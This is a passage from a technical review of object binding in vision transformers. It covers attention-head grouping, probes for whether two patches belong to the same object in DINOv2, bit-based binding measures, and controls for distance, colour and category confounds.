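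The order fits their suspicion, but both the training task and the amount of data change from row to row, so the table can't separate the two effects. The sequence isn't necessary for the simple task, since MAE reaches 98.0% without it.

Going through both stages isn't sufficient for judging pairs correctly either. Lepori and colleagues rendered 1,024 realistic images of pairs of objects on a table, with textured backgrounds and some objects partly hidden, and ran the trained models on them without further training. In CLIP, attention within objects again peaked at layer 3 and attention between objects at layer 6, and the model judged 93.9% of the pairs correctly. DINOv2 also went through both stages but got only 48.0% right, which is about chance. The results on these images rule out the explanation that heads merely avoid white patches, but not that they prefer nearby patches, because the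 parts of an object are still close together.

Experiments on what the patches contain give better evidence that the early layers combine an object's patches. Lepori and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream that hold an object's colour or shape, and tested them by copying their contents from one object to another to see whether the model's output changed. This worked in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, but in CLIP it dropped to chance or below from layer 5 on. While fitting the directions, they shuffled the source object's four patches, so the other object's top-right patch might receive the contents of the source's bottom-left patch. Each patch shows only part of the shape, so if the shape survives this shuffling, information about it has probably spread to all four patches, and only attention can move information between patches. When they tested the fitted directions,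 they copied each patch to its matching position, which is less demanding.

They also trained transformers from random weights on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, adding a reward for certain kinds of attention in a random selection of heads. Without the reward, test accuracy was 76.5%. Rewarding within-object attention in layers 3 to 5 raised it to 88.8%, rewarding attention to the other object in layers 6 and 7 raised it to 91.1%, and using both rewards raised it to 93.9%. So attention of this kind helps, at least when training uses the objects' known locations. But some of the gain may come from heads attending less to the 188 of 196 patches that show no object, because either reward also discourages attention to those patches. In the harder task, where the model needed several rewards at once, leaving out the within-object one lowered accuracy only from 91.4% to 87.7%.

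### Grouping early, context later

Pan and colleagues used photographs and compared a wider range of models. Their 16 vision transformers came from six families: the original supervised ViT; DeiT, which learns partly from a teacher model; CLIP; DINO; SimMIM, which predicts the pixels of masked patches; and I-JEPA, which predicts the internal representation of masked regions. On the Odd-One-Out images, they applied their mask measure to one patch from the odd object and one from the distractors.

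In most of the models, attention on what the researchers call the same objects dominated in the early layers. In deeper layers, attention gradually shifted to the background or to different objects. The researchers interpret this shift as gathering context. In SimMIM, however, attention on the same objects increased in the later layers, and this increase disappeared after further training on image classification. Since the architecture stayed the same, the training task must have caused the change.

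The distractors share a single mask, so their half of the "same objects" measure can't separate grouping by individual object from grouping by category. The half for the odd object is closer to the test needed for the two zebras. According to Mehrani and Tsotsos, the odd object usually belongs to the same category as the distractors but differs in something like colour, texture, size or orientation. In those cases, category alone can't explain greater attention from the odd object to itself than to the distractors. Colour still could, because the odd object is designed to look different. The main result averages the two halves, so it loses even this partial separation between object and category.

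Distance also complicates this measurement. Pan and colleagues placed each query patch where the scaled-down mask has its highest value, which is usually well inside an object. The neighbouring patches are then on the object too, so a head that attends only to the nearest patches will put nearly all its attention on the "same object". Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already found many such short-range heads in the lower layers. The shift from object to context in deeper layers could therefore be, at least partly, a shift from short-range to long-range attention.

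The same paper has a second analysis that doesn't involve images at all, and distance plays no direct role in it. It starts from the dot product of a query and a key. With $h_i$ and $h_j$ as the vectors of two patches, the two matrices of a head can be merged into one, and a singular value decomposition splits the merged matrix into pairs of directions:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j = \sum_n \sigma_n\,(h_i \cdot u_n)(v_n \cdot h_j)$$

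Each $u_n$ is a direction on the query side, $v_n$ is its partner on the key side, and $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the pair. In ViT-Base a head has at most 64 such pairs. A pair adds to the score when patch $i$ has a large component along $u_n$ and patch $j$ has a large component along $v_n$. If $\sigma_n$ is 2 and the two components are 3 and 1, the pair adds 6.

The cosine between $u_n$ and $v_n$ then shows what kind of patches the pair connects. If it is 1, the two directions coincide, and striped patches, say, attend to striped patches. If it is 0, the directions are unrelated, as when patches showing an animal's head attend to patches showing a leg. If it is negative, patches attend to their opposites. Pan and colleagues averaged the cosines with the strengths as weights:

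$$\bar{c} = \frac{\sum_n \sigma_n \cos(u_n, v_n)}{\sum_n \sigma_n}$$

A head with one pair of strength 3 and cosine 0.8 and another of strength 1 and cosine 0 would get 0.6.

The average cosine between query and key directions is high in early layers and tends to fall with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of 0, so the query and key directions in those layers are on average no more alike than random ones, unless positive and negative pairs cancel out. In DINO, DeiT, the pretrained SimMIM and the largest ViT models, the average rises again in the last few layers. Pan and colleagues suspect that the last layers are closest to the training task. Filling in masked patches would require consistency between patches, while classification would require evidence from different parts of the scene.

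These results support the premise of Mehrani and Tsotsos for early layers, where similar patches tend to attend to each other, but count against it as a general rule. They are harder to apply to binding, because similar patches can belong to different objects and one object can contain dissimilar patches. For example, a pair with a cosine of 1 that matches stripes to stripes links zebra A to zebra B as readily as to itself. Linking heads to legs, through a pair with a cosine of 0, could help join the parts of one animal, but it would also link A's head to B's leg. Among the pairs that Pan and colleagues could interpret, some connect different parts of an object, while others connect related objects or an object and its background. A falling cosine therefore means less attention to similar patches, but not necessarily less attention within objects. The method also leaves out the bias terms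 of queries and keys, one of which can raise a patch's attention score equally for all queries.

### Object heads and background heads

The most recent work on the subject concerns image encoders for multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, report that heads in these encoders divide into those that favour objects and those that favour the background. Their measure starts from the attention that a patch receives from all patches together:

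$$r_j = \sum_i a_{ij}$$

For each head and image, they compute the AUC with which $r_j$ ranks foreground patches above background patches. They use object masks from COCO photographs and leave out patches on the border. An AUC of 0.7 indicates a preference for objects and an AUC of 0.3 an equally strong preference for background, so they take the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC. They average this value over all images, layers and heads to get their specialisation index, which runs from 0.5 to 1.

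They trained two 32-layer encoders under identical conditions. In one, every patch could attend to the whole image in all layers. In the other, 28 layers restricted each patch to a fixed window of 64 patches, as some commercial models do to save computation. The encoder with full attention scored .606, and the one with windows scored .577. Among 16 publicly available encoders and multimodal models, the 11 with full attention scored between .610 and .648, and the five with windows scored between .584 and .586. DINOv2-Large, at .626, and DINOv3-Large, at .642, were trained without a language model, so the effect isn't specific to multimodal training.

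These values are modest. An index of .606 means that on average a head ranks a foreground patch and a background patch in its more common order about 61% of the time. Because the index is the larger of two values, its chance level is above .5. With 100 foreground and 400 background patches in random order, it would average about .526. The clean gap between the two groups of models is also based on fewer independent cases than it seems, because four of the five windowed models contain the same image encoder attached to language models of different sizes. Part of the gap comes from the windows themselves, since the attention that the 64 patches in a window receive must add up to 64, whatever they show. In a window that contains only sky, all the attention stays on the sky, even if the head would attend to the zebras without windows.

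A bigger difficulty for comparing objects is that $r_j$ doesn't record which patches the attention comes from. In an image of two zebras of equal size, the patches of each zebra might attend only to that zebra in one head, and only to the other zebra in another head. Both heads can give every patch the same received attention, and so the same index. He and colleagues therefore have evidence only for the loosest sense of grouping, the separation of foreground from background, though they measure it over all the patches and not just the [CLS] token, as in the DINO maps.

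He and colleagues also tested whether the specialised heads affect the model's performance. In the encoder with full attention, they replaced the value outputs of the eight most specialised heads with their averages, so that these heads no longer carried information about the particular image. The average score over 23 benchmark tasks fell by 1.25 points. Doing the same to the eight least specialised heads lowered it by 1.07 points, and the difference between the two groups was just as small in two other encoders. Removing all 16 heads at once had large effects on tasks that depend on seeing detail, including a drop of 16.7 points in reading text from images. They conclude that specialisation is a collective property of the heads. But removing every head in the layers concerned would damage an encoder whether or not its heads were specialised. The comparison between the two groups of eight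 is more informative, and it provides no evidence that a head's preference for objects or background determines how useful it is.

Across eight versions of the encoder, the index correlated with the benchmark average ($r = 0.858$), though each version had only one training run. Counting, the task that most clearly requires telling individual objects apart, only partly follows this pattern. The encoder with full attention scored 25.1 and the windowed one 22.3, but a hybrid that He and colleagues designed with the index in mind scored only 20.4, even though its index (.602) is close to that of full attention. They suggest that counting individual objects may need mechanisms their design lacks.

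## Can same-object membership be read from patch representations?

Same-object membership can largely be read from patch representations. Li and colleagues gave a small classifier the residual-stream vectors of two patches from DINOv2-Large, and it correctly judged whether the patches belonged to the same object 90.2% of the time. This kind of classifier is called a probe, and it learns from annotators' masks while the vision model stays frozen. A probe can detect a relation between two patches that don't attend to each other, which attention weights would not show, but it can also detect a relation that no head uses.

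### Five ways to compare two patches

Li and colleagues didn't know what form the IsSameObject relation would take, so they trained several probes, each limited to certain forms. In the formulas, $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of the two patches at one layer, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Swapping $x$ and $y$ doesn't change any probe's output.

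| Probe | Score | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$ | A weighted sum of features is enough |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sigma(x^\top W y + b)$, with $W$ diagonal | The relation sits in a few specialised components |
| Full quadratic | $\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$ | The relation is spread over combinations of components |
| Pointwise, class | $p^\top q$, with $p$ and $q$ as class probabilities | The model only distinguishes categories |
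| Pointwise, identity | $p^\top q$, with $p$ and $q$ as probabilities over individual objects | The model first assigns each patch to an object, then compares |

The linear probe adds up a separate score for each patch, which is a poor fit for a relation of sameness. Suppose one component of the vectors is 1 for patches of zebra A and −1 for patches of zebra B:

| Pair | $x$ | $y$ | $x + y$ | $xy$ |
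|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's head, A's leg | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B's head, B's leg | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| A's head, B's leg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Whatever the weight, the linear score of the mixed pair is halfway between the scores of the two same-zebra pairs, so no threshold can put the mixed pair below both. The product does separate the mixed pair from the same-zebra pairs.

The diagonal probe multiplies each component of $x$ by the same component of $y$ and learns one weight per component, or 1,024 weights in DINOv2-Large. The full quadratic probe can also multiply different components, for example one that is high for heads and one that is high for legs. The rows of $W_2$ are the rows of $W_1$ with some signs flipped. With $w_r$ as the rows of $W_1$ and $s_r$ as 1 or −1,

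$$x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y = \sum_r s_r\,(w_r \cdot x)(w_r \cdot y)$$

Patches that are alike in direction $w_r$ get a higher score when $s_r$ is 1 and a lower score when it is −1.

A head's query-key product, $h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$, has almost the same form as the quadratic probe. A head could therefore compute something like IsSameObject and direct more attention to patches with a high score, which is why Li and colleagues expected a quadratic probe to work. But in DINOv2-Large, a head can use at most 64 pairs of directions, while the full probe can use up to 1,024, although a penalty during training favours fewer. The probe also scores each pair of patches separately, whereas the softmax makes the attention one patch gives another depend on its scores for all the patches.

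The pointwise probes turn each patch into a list of probabilities before comparing patches. If the heads of two zebras, A and B, both have probabilities of 0.95 for "zebra" and 0.05 for "grass", the class probe scores the pair at 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, even though the heads belong to different animals. The identity probe could avoid this by using one slot for each zebra. If the probabilities over the two slots were (0.8, 0.2) for A's head, (0.7, 0.3) for A's leg and (0.1, 0.9) for B's head, it would score A's head and leg at 0.62 and the two heads at 0.26.

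### Accuracy on photographs

The photographs come from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with annotated objects. Li and colleagues resized and padded them to 518 by 518 pixels, which gives 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. In each pass through the data, they drew 64 patches per image and trained the pairwise probes, one for each layer, on the resulting pairs.

The full quadratic probe peaked at 90.2% accuracy at layer 18 of 24. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, so the probe removes 64% of that baseline's errors. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many same-object pairs the probe missed. Only 27.4% of the pairs are same-object pairs, so the probe could have missed more than a third of them if all its errors were of that kind. On one photograph of overlapping deer, however, the layer-18 probe distinguished the animals and linked separated parts of the same deer.

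From the middle layers on, the full quadratic probe did better than all the others. Li and colleagues conclude that the same-object relation is quadratic, is spread over many components, and involves more than category. The evidence that it is spread over many components is fairly direct, because the diagonal probe is a restricted version of the full quadratic probe. The conclusion that it is quadratic is less informative about DINOv2, because a linear probe cannot express sameness in any model. A linear probe can only learn that some kinds of patch tend to lie on large objects, which makes a match more likely.

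The comparison with the pointwise probes is less fair. Li and colleagues trained the quadratic probe on the same question they tested, whether two patches belong to the same object. They trained the class probe to name categories and the identity probe to sort patches into ten slots, which an algorithm matched to the true objects. These different training tasks may explain some of the gap. Still, we would expect the class probe to be less accurate if the vectors contained information about individual objects, because category alone can't distinguish A from B.

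Li and colleagues also tested three simpler similarity measures, training only the constant $b$ for each: the cosine between the two vectors, their dot product, and a similarity that uses the product of the next layer's own query and key matrices. The quadratic probe did better than all three. But the printed formulas put a minus sign in front of each similarity, which would give similar patches a lower score. If this isn't a misprint, the comparison was unfair to the simpler measures. The query-key measure also sums over all the heads of a layer, which could hide a single head that groups objects.

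Thresholding the distance between two patch embeddings predicted whether the patches belong to the same object with 77.16% accuracy. Singal later found that the decoded relation weakens as two patches of the same object lie further apart. Accuracy also depends on how the model was trained, and MAE peaked at only 76.3%.

### Three red cars and a red boat

Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the hardest case, two objects that look the same. Li and colleagues therefore made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another brand, and a red boat. A model that matched colours would link all four objects, and one that matched categories would link the three cars. A model would need some information about the individual cars to separate the identical pair.

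Li and colleagues applied the quadratic probe layer by layer. In the early layers, it linked patches with similar surfaces, such as a red car and the boat's red hull. In the middle layers, it mostly linked patches of the same car. In the later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object.

A simpler image with two identical cars and a boat shows the change in more detail. For two patches of the same object, the scores cluster around 0.5 in early layers and move towards 1 with depth, although some remain near 0 even in deep layers. For pairs with one patch from each car, the scores are correctly near 0 before layer 12, but then they rise, and by the last layer many are wrongly close to 1.

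Probe accuracy on ADE20K peaks at layer 18, after this merging has begun. When two patches in a photograph come from different objects, those objects are usually not identical, so a probe can still do well by using category. The layer with the highest accuracy therefore may not be the best one for telling individual objects apart.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model first uses position to keep similar objects apart and later discards it to make room for information about meaning. To test this, they trained linear probes to recover each patch's coordinates, and the probes' errors increased markedly at layer 21. They regard this as support, but the scores between the two cars had already begun to rise around layer 12. Losing position at layer 21 could contribute to the final merging, but it can't explain why the merging started.

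They also looked for the information that distinguishes identical objects without using a trained probe. They assume that the vector of each patch is the sum of a part for its features, $f$, and a part for binding, $b$:

$$h(x) = f(x) + b(x)$$

If patches $A_i$ and $B_i$ show the same spot on two identical cars, their features should be nearly equal, and subtracting one vector from the other should leave mostly binding:

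$$\Delta_{BA,i} = h(B_i) - h(A_i) \approx b(B_i) - b(A_i)$$

They placed four copies of a car so that the patch grid cut each one the same way, then subtracted the representations of car A's patches from those of the corresponding patches in cars B, C and D. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to these differences. In the first three directions, the differences formed three clusters, one each for cars B, C and D, which could be separated by planes. Patches of one car therefore share something that distinguishes them from the corresponding patches of another car.

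That something may simply be location. Every patch of car B has the same offset from its counterpart on car A, so a position code that changed steadily across the image would make all the differences for B the same. Li and colleagues allow for this by counting any positional difference as part of binding, but then the clusters can't show whether the vectors contain anything about objects besides their location. The low number of dimensions is also unsurprising with so few cars, since the centres of three clusters always lie in one plane. A test with dozens of copies of the car would show whether the number of dimensions stays small.

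### How much binding information is there?

Accuracy on pairs is hard to compare between datasets, and it doesn't separate binding from good knowledge of features. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a measure in bits. (Three of the researchers behind the IsSameObject study also worked on this one, so the two aren't fully independent.) An object is a combination of features, such as "red square". For each image, the feature code $F$ lists which features are present, and the object code $O$ lists which combinations are present. If $Z$ is the model's representation of the image, the binding information is

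$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before looking at the representation, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose half the images show a red apple and a green pear, and the other half show a green apple and a red pear. Every image has the same features, so $H(F)$ is 0, but the two sets of objects are equally likely, so $H(O)$ is 1 bit. The network with one unit per feature has 0 bits of binding information because it responds identically to both sets. A representation that always reveals the right pairing has 1 bit.

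In more varied images, knowing the features also narrows down the objects. Huang and colleagues subtract that part to get the conditional binding information, and they divide by the available uncertainty to get a proportion:

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z), \qquad \beta = \frac{I(O;Z)}{H(O)}$$

$H(O)$ follows from how the images are generated, but $H(O \mid Z)$ has to be estimated with probes. A probe assigns a probability to each object's presence, and its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer) can't fall below $H(O \mid Z)$. A weak probe therefore makes the estimate of unconditional binding information too low. The conditional version subtracts one probe-based estimate from another, so a weak feature probe can raise the result.

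Huang and colleagues probe for the objects in an image one at a time because the objects aren't independent, and they give each probe the correct answers for the earlier objects. The probes did clearly worse without those answers.

Their main images contain 18 shapes each, drawn from 64 combinations of 8 colours and 8 shapes. Each image uses 6 colours and 6 shapes, and 18 of the 36 possible combinations. In the test set, $H(O)$ is 39.9 bits and $H(F)$ is only 7.0 bits, so most of the uncertainty concerns how the features go together. The results for DINOv2-Large are:

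| Tokens | Probe | Binding information (bits) | Share of $H(O)$ | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | Linear | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| [CLS] | Quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| [CLS] | Four-layer network | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention and quadratic | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe detects almost no binding beyond the features, while the quadratic probe detects nearly as much as a far larger network does. Huang and colleagues then made all the probes for red objects share one set of weights for "red", all the probes for squares share one set for "square", and so on. This increased the loss by only 2.4 bits. So to a large extent, a probe can detect a red square in [CLS] by multiplying a score for red by a score for square.

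For the patch tokens, each probe learned a query that gives the most useful patches more weight, then took a weighted average of the patches. When the object was in the image, its own patch almost always got the highest weight. The probe learned this attention itself, so the result isn't evidence about DINOv2's heads. It also tests a different kind of binding from IsSameObject. If one patch shows enough of a red square to reveal both its colour and its shape, that patch already contains both features, and no head has to connect separate patches. The 92.2% therefore shows that the patch tokens keep the features of different objects apart, but not that the model has grouped the patches of a large object.

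Binding was harder to decode when objects hid each other. In artificial 3D scenes, the share of conditional binding information in DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% with a high camera to 45.0% with a low one, where more objects overlapped. On photographs with annotated colours, it was 41.8%. These figures come from [CLS] combined with an average of all patch tokens, so they aren't comparable with the 92.2%.

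Huang and colleagues also prove that binding information can't increase from one layer to the next. All the information available to the model about the objects is already in the pixels, and processing can lose some of it but not add any. This is compatible with the IsSameObject probe's accuracy rising for most of the network in DINOv2, because the proof is about all the tokens together and the probe receives only two of them. Attention can bring information from the rest of the image into those two vectors, and later layers can also put existing information into a form that a simple probe can read.

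The same paper criticises the IsSameObject probe for assuming that each patch belongs to one well-isolated object, which fails for a patch on the border between two zebras. The measure in bits avoids this problem but requires a fixed list of features and objects, which is easy to write for coloured shapes and much harder for photographs.

### Decodable and used

None of these probes show that the model uses the information they detect. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use. For the zebras, the residual vectors might contain enough information about position, colour and category for a trained probe to identify which patches belong to the same zebra, even if no head combines that information.

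*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this concern. The study breaks a model's activations into features and ranks them by how well they agree with a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high in both rankings changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on, or the same number of random features. A probe's weights therefore don't show which features affect the model's output.

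The mismatch can occur in both directions in a vision transformer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer model to count 1 to 10 black shapes, each filling exactly one or three patches. They then copied a patch's vector from one image into another during processing to see whether the count changed. For example, they replaced the vector of a square in a one-shape image with the vector of the same square from a two-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2.

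Linear probes, by contrast, recovered the count only weakly from a shape's patches in those middle layers. In the last layers, they recovered it with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the patches there no longer changed the answer. Probes on the [CLS] token passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but the token affected the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images with this one small model, and counting is a different task from binding, so the layers won't carry over to DINOv2. But their results mean that a peak in decoding accuracy at layer 18 doesn't prove that the model uses the relation there.

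### Attention weights and the probe's scores

Li and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that DINOv2 uses IsSameObject. The first is the correlation between the probe's scores at one layer and the attention weights at the next. It was 0.163 and 0.201 in two middle layers, but there was hardly any correlation in the early layers. In some deeper layers, patches attended strongly to background patches with low scores, perhaps because the model used those background patches for storage.

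These correlations are weak. A straight-line relation with the probe's scores accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variation in attention (the squares of the correlations). The correlations also come from a single artificial image, the one with two identical cars and a boat. Li and colleagues report that they are statistically significant, but an image has almost 1.9 million ordered pairs of patches, and with that many pairs even a tiny correlation can be significant.

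Li and colleagues reasonably expected a modest value because attention does many things besides binding. The formula also doesn't separate the heads, so one strongly grouping head among 16 could produce a weak overall correlation. But a weak correlation is equally possible if no head uses the same-object relation, because two nearby patches of the same colour would tend to have both a high probe score and a high attention weight, without either causing the other. This evidence is therefore not enough to support the paper's claim that the signal "actively guides attention".

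### Shuffling the binding component

The second kind of evidence comes from changing the vectors. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues used the trained probe's matrix to extract what they call the binding component of each patch. They then randomly shuffled these components among the image's patches, so that a patch of zebra A might get the component of a patch of grass. They left the rest of each vector unchanged.

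They measured the effect on segmentation, the task of marking which parts of an image belong to what, using mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for one region is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover. If the true zebra covers 20 patches, the prediction covers 18 and they share 15, the score is 15/23, or about 0.65. The mIoU is the average of these scores.

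Semantic mIoU compares regions by category, while instance mIoU compares them by individual object. If a model marks zebra A (20 patches) and zebra B (10 patches) as a single region labelled "zebra", its semantic score for zebras is perfect. Its instance score is 0.33, the average of 20/30 for A and 0 for B, which has no region of its own.

Li and colleagues also measured the DINO loss, which is lower when the model does better at matching different crops of an image.

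| Share of patches shuffled | Semantic mIoU (%) | Instance mIoU (%) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

Instance segmentation lost 20% of its score and semantic segmentation lost 11%. One would expect instance segmentation to lose more if the component contained information about individual objects. But the component clearly contains other information as well, since semantic segmentation also got worse, and labeling a leg as "zebra" doesn't require knowing which zebra it belongs to.

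In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used the true object masks to improve the component. They replaced each patch's binding component $b_i$ with a mixture of $b_i$ and the average over all the patches of its object:

$$\tilde{b}_i = (1 - \alpha)\,\bar{b}_{\text{object}} + \alpha\, b_i$$

With $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 0$ all patches of zebra A get the same component.

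| $\alpha$ | Semantic mIoU (%) | Instance mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 44.14 | 35.14 |
| 0.5 | 44.91 | 36.37 |
| 0 (full replacement) | 43.59 | 37.02 |

Full replacement improved instance segmentation by 1.88 points and made semantic segmentation slightly worse. Semantic segmentation may have worsened because averaging removes differences between an object's patches that help identify its category. The gain for instance segmentation is small given that the experimenters supplied the correct grouping. Either the later layers pass on little of the improvement, or the simple segmentation classifier can't make much use of it.

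The segmentation scores are weaker evidence than they seem against the objection that the model may not use the same-object relation, because Li and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the altered vectors each time. Such a classifier is itself a probe, so its lower score means that less information about objects is decodable at the end of the network, not that DINOv2 was using that information. The DINO loss, which rose by 9%, is better evidence because it comes from the model's own training task.

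However, Li and colleagues don't compare this with shuffling another component of the same size. Moving any substantial part of the vectors to the wrong patches could increase the loss, whether that part held information about objects, colours or textures. They call the clean split into features and binding a simplification, and say they haven't established a causal relationship between binding and performance on later tasks. They tested only segmentation, so the effect on tasks such as visual reasoning is unknown.

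Li and colleagues did not report how shuffling the binding component changed attention, which would be the most useful measurement for attention heads. If a head at layer 19 used this component, shuffling it at layer 18 should reduce that head's within-object attention share, and by more than shuffling an unrelated component would. Measuring individual heads gives stronger results than Li and colleagues' overall correlation. In *Objects as Addresses*, the attention weights of one DINOv2 head reach a same-instance AUC of .795 on the held-out VOC images, against .563 for the plain similarity of the residual vectors.

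## How much of the grouping is only similar colour, short distance or shared category?

Two patches of one zebra usually lie close together, look alike and share a category. A score can therefore separate same-object pairs from different-object pairs without any information about which zebra each patch belongs to. Researchers check for this by scoring pairs with only one of these cues, and by comparing only pairs that match on that cue.

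### How far each cue gets alone

Sabri and colleagues took pairs of patches from COCO photographs in which both patches show the same category, and tested how well closeness alone tells same-instance pairs from pairs that join two instances. The AUC is 0.79. If one draws a pair of each kind at random, the same-instance pair is the closer one about four times out of five. The reason is geometric: two patches of one bus can't be further apart than the bus is long, while patches on two buses can lie at opposite ends of the picture. (This is distance in the image, unlike the "distance-based" baseline of Li and colleagues, which uses the distance between two patch vectors.)

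Category does even better on the kind of pairs that Li and colleagues used for their IsSameObject probe. Those pairs can join any two patches, including background and objects of different categories. On pairs of this kind from VOC images, Sabri and colleagues found that category agreement alone reaches an AUC of 0.948. It is easy to see why. Two patches of one object always agree in category, so a same-object pair beats every different-object pair whose categories differ and ties with the rest. If $f$ is the share of different-object pairs that agree in category, then

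$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1 - f) + \tfrac{1}{2} f = 1 - \tfrac{f}{2}$$

An AUC of 0.948 corresponds to an $f$ of about 0.10. So category alone can separate about nine tenths of the different-object pairs, even in images chosen because they show several objects of one category.

Pairs that join two instances of the same category are even rarer in ADE20K, the dataset that Li and colleagues used. Sabri and colleagues reconstructed the sampling and found that only 1.0% of all pairs were of this kind. A program that identified categories perfectly but couldn't distinguish individual objects would get only those pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 99.0%. The IsSameObject probe reached 90.2%, which is compatible with a model that can't tell apart two objects of the same category, such as two zebras. Evidence that DINOv2 can do so has to come from elsewhere, such as the test image with identical red cars.

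Sabri and colleagues give no comparable figure for raw colour, although one would be easy to compute, so colour's contribution has to be estimated indirectly.

The choice of pairs also changes which part of the network scores highest. On the broad pairs, the top score in DINOv2 comes from key similarity (the cosine between the keys of two patches) at layer 11, head 3. For a patch on one bus, this similarity is also high on the other bus. Key similarity at layer 9, head 7 reaches an AUC of 0.82 when the pairs differ in distance but only 0.63 when they don't, a loss of about three fifths of its lead over chance. Choosing this head for its higher score would therefore mean choosing mostly a detector of nearby patches. Layer 10, head 2 scores highest when both category and offset are controlled, and also when the only restriction is to leave out the background.

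### Offset matching with six patches

An offset is the number of rows and columns from one patch to the other. Offset matching uses equally many same-instance and different-instance pairs at every offset. Suppose one row of an image shows zebra A in columns 1 to 3 and zebra B in columns 4 to 6. The six patches form 15 pairs:

| Offset | Same-zebra pairs | Cross-zebra pairs | Kept of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
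| 1 column | 1–2, 2–3, 4–5, 5–6 | 3–4 | 1 |
| 2 columns | 1–3, 4–6 | 2–4, 3–5 | 2 |
| 3 columns | none | 1–4, 2–5, 3–6 | 0 |
| 4 columns | none | 1–5, 2–6 | 0 |
| 5 columns | none | 1–6 | 0 |

Suppose a score depends only on distance and is higher for closer patches. Before matching, there are 6 × 9 = 54 comparisons between a same-zebra pair and a cross-zebra pair. The same-zebra pair scores higher in 44, ties in 8 and scores lower in 2. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 48/54, or 0.89. Matching keeps the single cross-zebra pair at distance 1, one randomly chosen same-zebra pair at that distance, and all four pairs at distance 2. Each kind then has one pair at distance 1 and two at distance 2. In the nine remaining comparisons, the same-zebra pair scores higher in two, ties in five and scores lower in two, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

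The same holds for any score that depends only on the offset, because both kinds of pair then get the same scores equally often. In photographs the offset also has a vertical part, so pairs need to be matched on direction as well as length. Two zebras standing side by side produce many horizontal cross-zebra pairs, while pairs within one zebra can also run from its back down to its hooves. If pairs were matched only on length, a head that favours vertical neighbours would seem to tell the zebras apart.

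Sabri and colleagues keep at most 12 pairs of each kind per offset, so that the most common offsets don't dominate. They also drop images with fewer than 24 pairs, which would exclude the six-patch example. This leaves 71,390 pairs in the 101 held-out VOC images and 938,606 pairs in the 1,414 COCO images.

The small table also shows a drawback of matching. Offsets longer than either zebra disappear because no same-zebra pair has them, and the remaining cross-zebra pairs all lie close to the border between the animals. A matched test therefore mainly measures whether a head separates patches on either side of that border, and to a much lesser extent whether it groups the far ends of a large object.

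### What matched pairs still differ in

In the example, every cross-zebra pair has the outline of an animal between its patches, and no same-zebra pair does. A head whose attention stopped at strong edges would get a perfect score without linking patches to a whole zebra. Outlines are one of the best clues to where an object ends, so calling this a confound is a little unfair, but stopping at edges would be a more local mechanism than "object binding" suggests. The body-part test of Sabri and colleagues reduces the difference in edges between same-object and different-object pairs, because one person's head and torso often have a collar between them. Some imbalance can remain, since the test balances part combinations and offsets but not the number of edges. Tartaglini and Lepori disrupt the outline by rotating or relocating patches, and their probes still do far better than the 50.1% they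 would get by always giving the more common answer, so continuous outlines can't be the only cue, at least for probes.

Colour is also not controlled. If one bus is red and the other white, two red patches are more likely to come from the same bus, at any offset. The residual vectors suggest that colour alone is not enough to separate most pairs. Sabri and colleagues compared these vectors by cosine similarity at the layer where this works best on the development images, and in DINOv2 got an AUC of only 0.563 on VOC and 0.565 on COCO. If colour differences were enough, vectors from some early layer would probably do better than that. This evidence is not conclusive, because cosine similarity mixes colour with everything else in the vectors, including position.

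Two other tests address appearance more directly. One pastes pixel-identical copies of a zebra into a single image, so colour and texture can't distinguish them, and the selected heads in DINOv2 and DINOv3 still keep the copies apart. The other, the body-part test, uses patches that can't be grouped by resemblance.

Identical copies also show why no test can remove position altogether. Only position can begin to distinguish them, as Li and colleagues prove for a single attention layer. Offset matching removes only relative position, so a head can still use absolute position. For example, a head in which every patch attends to its own half of the image, left or right, would separate the zebras perfectly on the matched pairs in the six-patch example, but only because the border between them happens to fall in the middle.

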